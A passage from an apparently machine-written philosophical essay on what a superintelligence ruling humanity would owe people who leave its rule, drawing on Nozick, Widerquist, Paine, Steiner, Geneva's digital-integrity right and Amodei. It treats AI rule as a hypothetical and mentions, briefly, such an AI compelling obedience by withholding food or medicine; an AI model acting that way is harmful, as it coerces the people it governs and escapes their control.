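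One group of Hutterites did get a share of colony property. After the 1992 decision, Manitoba's hundred or so colonies split almost evenly between supporters and opponents of a senior elder. Some colonies divided internally, and both sides went to court over the assets. Several years later the leaders agreed to end the lawsuits by dividing those colonies' assets in proportion to each side's numbers. The faction was large enough to keep the colonies in court for years, which a single family could not have done. People who left a superintelligence's rule would have as little bargaining power as a single family, however many of them there were.

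### Making up for the loss

Even Nozick, as strict a defender of property rights as any major philosopher, would not leave Ana with only 18 years. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a protection agency that comes to dominate a territory, though some people, whom he calls independents, have not joined it. The agency forbids them to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable, so they can no longer defend their rights in the usual way. Nozick argues that the agency must compensate them for this disadvantage, and that the cheapest way is to protect them against its own clients.

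His principle covers bans on risky activities that are an ordinary and important part of life. A man with epilepsy might drive for years without an accident. If others, for their own safety, forbid him to drive, they should cover the extra cost of taxis. But they owe nothing to someone they forbid to play Russian roulette on strangers.

Leavers are in much the same position as Nozick's independents. If the AI forbids them to build weapons or a rival AI, they can't defend themselves against the stayers' technology. By his principle, the AI must protect them from the stayers, though not from one another. Nozick thought a similar limit would discourage people from staying out of the agency just to get free protection.

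This would restore only part of what Ana lost. Suppose 4 of her 7 lost years come from dangers the stayers create, and the other 3 from the decline of hospitals and trades. Nozick's principle covers the 4 years but not the 3, because the doctors who moved inside broke no rule and took nothing that belonged to her. She would have 22 healthy years, 3 fewer than without the AI. Barry's distinction between kinds of exit costs left a similar gap.

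An argument about emigration could help to close it. In *The Right of Exit*, Sam (2021) argues that a legitimate state may tax people who have moved abroad if their leaving seriously and unjustly harms those who remain. One of his reasons is the brain drain, in which skilled people leave the countries that need them. In Ana's world, the doctors have moved to the AI's side, and the patients they left behind are the leavers. If Sam is right, those doctors might owe their old patients something. Taxing each of them for choosing a longer life seems harsh, but the AI drew them away and could replace them at very little cost.

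Nozick also limits what people may own. Locke had said that someone may take an unowned thing if "enough, and as good" remains for others. Nozick takes this to mean that taking the thing must not leave others worse off than if it had remained free for anyone to use. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. But a medical researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it except on his own terms. He made it from ordinary chemicals that others can still get, so nobody is worse off than if he had never invented it.

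The researcher's defence works for the AI's medicine, but only while raw materials remain plentiful. A superintelligence might use a lot of land, metal and sunlight. If its solar panels shaded the leavers' fields, or it mined all the copper they needed for a power grid, it would be more like the owner of the water hole. Suppose this cut the healthy years Ana could expect outside from 18 to 10. The AI would then owe her 15 years rather than 7, or it could give back the land.

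The AI might also owe more over time. Nozick considers a man who finds a natural cure somewhere remote and takes all of it. At first this makes nobody worse off, since nobody else would have found it. But the chance that somebody would have found it grows over the years, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the man's rights. Human doctors would likewise have gone on learning without the AI. If they had added one healthy year per decade, a 60-year-old woman born a century after Ana would have had 35 years ahead of her in a world without the AI, so restoring only Ana's 25 years would leave her 10 years short.

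G. A. Cohen thought Nozick's comparison was too lenient on owners. Suppose two people live off the same unowned land. One takes all of it, farms it better, and hires the other as a labourer for slightly more than he used to gather for himself. Nozick's proviso allows this, because the labourer is no worse off. But the labourer might have farmed the land just as well if he had taken it first, or they might have agreed to run it together. Compensation puts Ana in this labourer's position, because it restores what she had before and leaves all the gains to whoever got there first.

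### Enough to be able to refuse

Compensation gives Ana her old prospects back, which were decent, but some people had much worse ones. A 60-year-old with untreated diabetes, in a country without working hospitals, might have had 3 healthy years ahead of him if nobody had built the AI. Compensation would guarantee him those 3 years and no more. If that seems far too little, the reason to give him more must be something other than making up for a loss.

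The philosopher Karl Widerquist argues in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013) that free people must have the power to say no, meaning that they can refuse to work for or cooperate with others and still live decently. People who could hunt, fish or farm on common land had this power. Once others own all the land and the law keeps everyone else off it, a person without property can choose which owner to serve but must serve one or go hungry. Widerquist concludes that those who control the resources owe everyone an unconditional income large enough to live on.

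His argument applies well to an AI that controlled the farmland and power stations, because it could make people obey just by not feeding those who refused. The argument also explains why support should not depend on good behaviour. If leavers lost their income for criticising the AI, they would still not be free to refuse its demands after leaving.

Widerquist bases his minimum on needs, so it would not rise whenever stayers got richer. With 18 healthy years, Ana may already be above it, and the AI would then owe her nothing more on this ground. The man with diabetes would get his insulin. A minimum could also be relative to what stayers have. If it were a fifth of their remaining years, it would be 40 years if they live another 200, and 280 if they live another 1,400. A relative standard was hard to believe as a test of whether Ana stays voluntarily, but it is more plausible as a measure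 of what she should get, because the AI can help more as its medicine improves.

How much the AI would have to sacrifice to help leavers also matters. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it muddies his clothes. If treating leavers were as small a sacrifice for the AI as muddy clothes are for the passer-by, it would be hard to justify stopping at any minimum lifespan below 150 years. A defender of the AI could answer that dying at 78 is not like drowning at four. That answer is reasonable today, when everyone dies by about 120, but it would be much less reasonable once the AI could prevent the death with an injection.

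Taylor gives a political reason for supporting leavers. He is a republican, meaning that he cares most about protecting people from arbitrary power. He wants the state to pay for things that let the weak leave, such as relocation vouchers, job training and a basic income, rather than send officials to supervise families and workplaces. An inspector who could tell husbands and wives how to divide the housework would himself have a good deal of arbitrary power. A wife with a shelter place, a restraining order and a retraining voucher can protect herself without an inspector.

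Taylor acknowledges that subsidies also give power to whoever hands them out. Officials who decide who qualifies can play favourites, so he sees some advantage in unconditional benefits. But the state must still collect the money, and interest groups have more to gain from influencing a larger state. An AI would hardly need to tax anyone to support leavers, which removes the problem of collecting the money. It could still play favourites if it decided who had a good enough reason to leave, so it would do better to give every leaver the same amount without asking for a reason.

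Sharp adds a reason that applies especially strongly to a superintelligence. He thinks people have a complaint against being ruled by someone who stands above them. The usual remedy is to make the relationship more equal, for instance by giving everyone a vote, and the right to emigrate lets people escape whatever inequality remains. No reform could make Ana a superintelligence's equal, so she would have to rely almost entirely on being able to escape. It therefore matters more that she has the means to leave.

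Money could not replace some of what Ana would lose. Sharp points out that leaving a country burdens people even if the state pays them to go. The AI could not give Ana back her sister, who wants to stay. Hänni mentions the possibility of copying each person, so that one copy leaves and the other stays. Her sister would then have the Ana who stayed, but the Ana who left would still be without her sister.

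In June 2023, more than 94% of voters in Geneva approved a right to digital integrity, which gives a small guarantee of this kind to people who want to do without digital technology. Under Article 21A of the République et canton de Genève's *Constitution*, the right includes protection against the abuse of personal data, security online, a right to be forgotten, and a right to a life offline. The article doesn't define an offline life. One natural reading is that a pensioner without a smartphone must still be able to deal with the canton on paper or at a counter. She would keep her pension and still be able to use buses and hospitals, so she would give up far less than Ana.

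The right's clearest effect so far has been on other constitutions. *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (The Swiss Times, 2024) reports that 91.51% of voters in the canton of Neuchâtel approved a similar right in November 2024, on a turnout of just under 29%. *The Adoption of the Right to Digital Integrity in the Geneva Constitution* (Roussel, 2026) reports that several more cantons are introducing it and that enforcing it raises questions. Lawyers disagree about whether the right adds anything. According to Swissinfo, law professor Florence Guillaume thinks digital life has its own problems that call for a new right, while her colleague Pascal Mahon thinks the federal constitution already covers general violations of digital integrity.

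Roussel thinks the right is mainly meant to shift the burden of proof about harm from personal data in the individual's favour. Such a shift would help Ana a great deal, because she can't show that the AI has no good reason to withhold a treatment. The AI would instead have to show that it had a good reason, and would owe her the treatment if it couldn't.

Geneva's experience also suggests why a right to live without a technology costs more per person as fewer people use it. If a paper office costs a million francs a year, that is 100 francs for each of 10,000 users but 10,000 francs for each of 100. A hospital for leavers would have the same problem. An ordinary government might eventually close it, but a superintelligence with abundant machine labour would find that much harder to justify.

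### A share of the gains

Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone, and that a farmer owns the improvements he makes but owes the community rent for the ground. He proposed using this rent to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. He insisted that the money was a right, not charity, and wanted rich people to receive it too.

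Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner have developed this idea. They agree with Nozick that people own themselves and what they make, but deny that the first person to reach a natural resource may keep it all. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Steiner argues that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources. On this view, an AI that used the planet's metals and sunlight would have to pay Ana her share, wherever she lived and whether or not she obeyed.

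How much she would get depends on how much of the AI's wealth comes from nature. Nozick cites the economist David Friedman's suggestion that income from unimproved land and raw materials makes up at most about 5% of American national income. An equal share of that would not buy much medicine. But the proportion could be far higher after superintelligence. If machines did nearly all the work and could build more machines cheaply, the main things in short supply would be matter, energy and space for the machines.

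Hänni's arithmetic gives some idea of the amounts. With about 10 reachable galaxies for each person alive, 8 billion people could divide 80 billion galaxies. Hänni does not demand an equal division. The guaranteed minimum is one thousandth of it:

10 galaxies ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 of a galaxy per person

Each person's minimum would be a hundredth of a galaxy, which is a billion stars if the galaxy has 100 billion, roughly as many as the Milky Way. So 100 people could pool their shares and claim a galaxy for themselves. If every person alive claimed the minimum, they would take 80 million galaxies and leave 99.9% of the total for other uses. Hänni thinks an AI's takeoff would have gone massively wrong if it left any living person with less than this minimum.

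The main proposal asks for even less, since all the leavers would share one galaxy. If a million people left, their guaranteed shares would total 10,000 galaxies, and equal shares would total 10 million. The objection that leavers would use up resources other people need is therefore very weak, at least on this scale. Hänni suggests that the amount given to leavers should perhaps grow with their number.

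But a share of natural resources, even a billion stars, would not give Ana a right to the treatment she needs to live longer. If the AI wanted more matter and energy, she might be able to trade most of her stars for injections and keep one to live near. Leavers would then have something the AI wanted, which they otherwise lack. This depends on the AI respecting her ownership, because otherwise it could take the stars without giving her anything.

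A claim to the medicine itself needs a different argument. Companies have trained AI systems on an enormous amount of what people have written, drawn and recorded. If a superintelligence grew out of such systems, some of its abilities would come from the work of people like Ana, who spent years writing recipes and debating online. Paine similarly argued that almost everything people earn beyond what they could make with their own hands comes from living in society, so they owe part of it back.

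Paying people for their individual contributions would give odd results. Suppose Ana wrote 100,000 of the 10 trillion words that trained the AI, or one word in 100 million. An equal share among 8 billion people would be one part in 8 billion, so Ana would get 80 times an equal share. A farmer who never published a word would get nothing. Anyone who wants equal shares must therefore argue that the human record is a common inheritance, as Paine thought land was.

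But everyone may use a common inheritance. A baker owes no royalties to the descendants of whoever invented bread, and the AI's makers could say that they only read what anyone could read. That would be a good reply if leavers were free to use the record in the same way, but they would not be if the AI banned rival superintelligences. Its makers would have used the common record to build a superintelligence and then stopped everyone else from doing so, much as the first farmer in Cohen's example took all the land. The ban may be necessary for everyone's safety, but by the reasoning Nozick applied to drivers with epilepsy, that would be a reason to compensate people for it. Ana could then fairly ask for at least some of the medicine that a second AI might have given her.

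### Expensive tastes and unpaid debts

Critics might say that Ana's independence is a luxury and she should pay for it herself. Ronald Dworkin, in *What Is Equality?* (1981), imagines Louis, who deliberately develops a taste for plovers' eggs and rare old claret. Louis now needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied, but few would think they owed him the extra money. The AI's defenders might see no difference between Louis and a woman who turns down 200 years of life and then asks for help with the consequences.

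Ana did not set out to acquire her taste. Governing herself, or at least being governed by other humans, was ordinary and free until someone built the AI. Her request may not be expensive either, since treating her outside would cost about as much as treating her inside, and she would need treatment for 50 fewer years. The objection has no force against compensation, because people who cause a loss must compensate the victim whether or not they approve of how the victim lives. It also doesn't apply to an equal share that stayers receive too. It has some force against a generous minimum that only leavers would get, particularly if human stayers had to work to provide it.

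Some people think leavers instead owe a debt to the society they leave. Sam imagines wealthy Texan oilmen who renounce their American citizenship because they dislike a new president's taxes. The country loses their taxes, their capital and what it spent on educating them. Sam argues that emigrants can owe their old compatriots duties of justice, repayment for past investment in them, and a fair share of the cost of policies they had a chance to shape. He would tax the richest first, and those who leave for economic reasons before those who leave for political ones.

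Little of this applies to Ana. Human taxpayers paid for her schooling before the AI existed, and some of them may be leaving too. She had no vote on the AI's policies. She is leaving for political reasons, and no stayer will pay more because she left. If humans ran a dam and only one engineer knew how to operate it, he might owe the people downstream some training for his replacement before he left, but even he would owe them very little when a superintelligence could run it instead.

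Sam also worries that people will threaten to leave to extract concessions. The AI could ignore such threats, but a subsidy might still attract people who had no objection to its rule and only wanted the stars. Paying stayers the same share would solve this, since nobody would get richer by leaving.

### Support that the AI could take back

Leavers who live on the AI's payments still depend on it. People in a village that needs a grant every year will be careful about what they say before it is renewed, and they might censor themselves even if the AI never mentions the grant. They would then be living under some of the AI's influence without the benefits they gave up by leaving.

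The AI could lessen this by giving support in advance, such as a warehouse of spare machines. If it delivered 30 years of hospital supplies on the first day and broke its promise after 10 years, the village would still have 20 years to train chemists and build workshops. Land, tools and seed would give leavers more independence than money, which is useful only if someone will sell to them. But a village could waste its stock in the first year, or face a new disease for which it had stored nothing.

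Leavers would be in the AI's power with or without its support. It could always take back whatever it had given them, in any form, and even leavers who received nothing would depend on it not to attack them. Refusing support would therefore make them poorer without making them much safer. They would have good reason to refuse only if accepting it led them to forget how to look after themselves, and they could guard against that by keeping their own clinics and farms running.

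### Leavers as an underclass

Dario Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, has the opposite worry in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He fears that the people least able to make good decisions will turn down the technologies that would help them decide better. They would fall further and further behind, and might become a "dystopian underclass". In a passage that North (2025) reproduces in *RDN on Dario 110125*, Amodei compares such people to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. He also writes that he doesn't think it would be ethical to coerce them.

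The worry is serious because a fixed minimum of 40 healthy years would not stop the gap from growing. Stayers with 200 years ahead of them would have 5 times as many as leavers, and stayers with 1,400 would have 35 times as many. Leavers might find it hard even to understand what they were refusing. Geneva's constitution responds to a milder version of this problem. The article that protects an offline life also commits the canton to promoting digital inclusion. A government can do both, for example by keeping paper forms and offering free computer classes.

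But Amodei is describing people who reject a technology, while Ana wants the technology and rejects the ruler. If she ends up in an underclass, it will be because the AI gives its medicine only to those who obey. The fear of an underclass is therefore a reason to let leavers take as much as they will accept. It would be perverse to keep them inside for that reason when the AI could prevent most of the poverty by sending supplies.

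### Children who never chose to leave

The leavers' children are the most likely to form an underclass. Ana can weigh 18 years against 200 for herself, but a child born outside has made no such choice. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion for herself, yet courts regularly order one for her child. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) that even if parents may become martyrs themselves, it does not follow that they may make martyrs of their children.

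Even if adults could give up every claim to support, they could not give up their children's. The AI would owe a sick child treatment directly, over the parents' objection if the child would otherwise die. It is less clear whether the AI should also give healthy children rejuvenation, since nobody needs that before middle age, and by then they could decide for themselves. The AI could hold each child's share until she was 18, and then let her take it outside or come back with it. Her parents might resent the offer, but they would not have to do anything.

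If only the first leavers received shares, population growth would dilute them. If 100 founders settled a galaxy of 100 billion stars and their numbers doubled every 50 years, there would be about 107 billion people after 1,500 years, and each person's share would have fallen from a billion stars to roughly one. One star would still be plenty for anybody, but that many people on a single planet would probably go hungry. Well before the population of a planet grew that large, the founders' descendants would need either a new grant of land or somewhere else to go.
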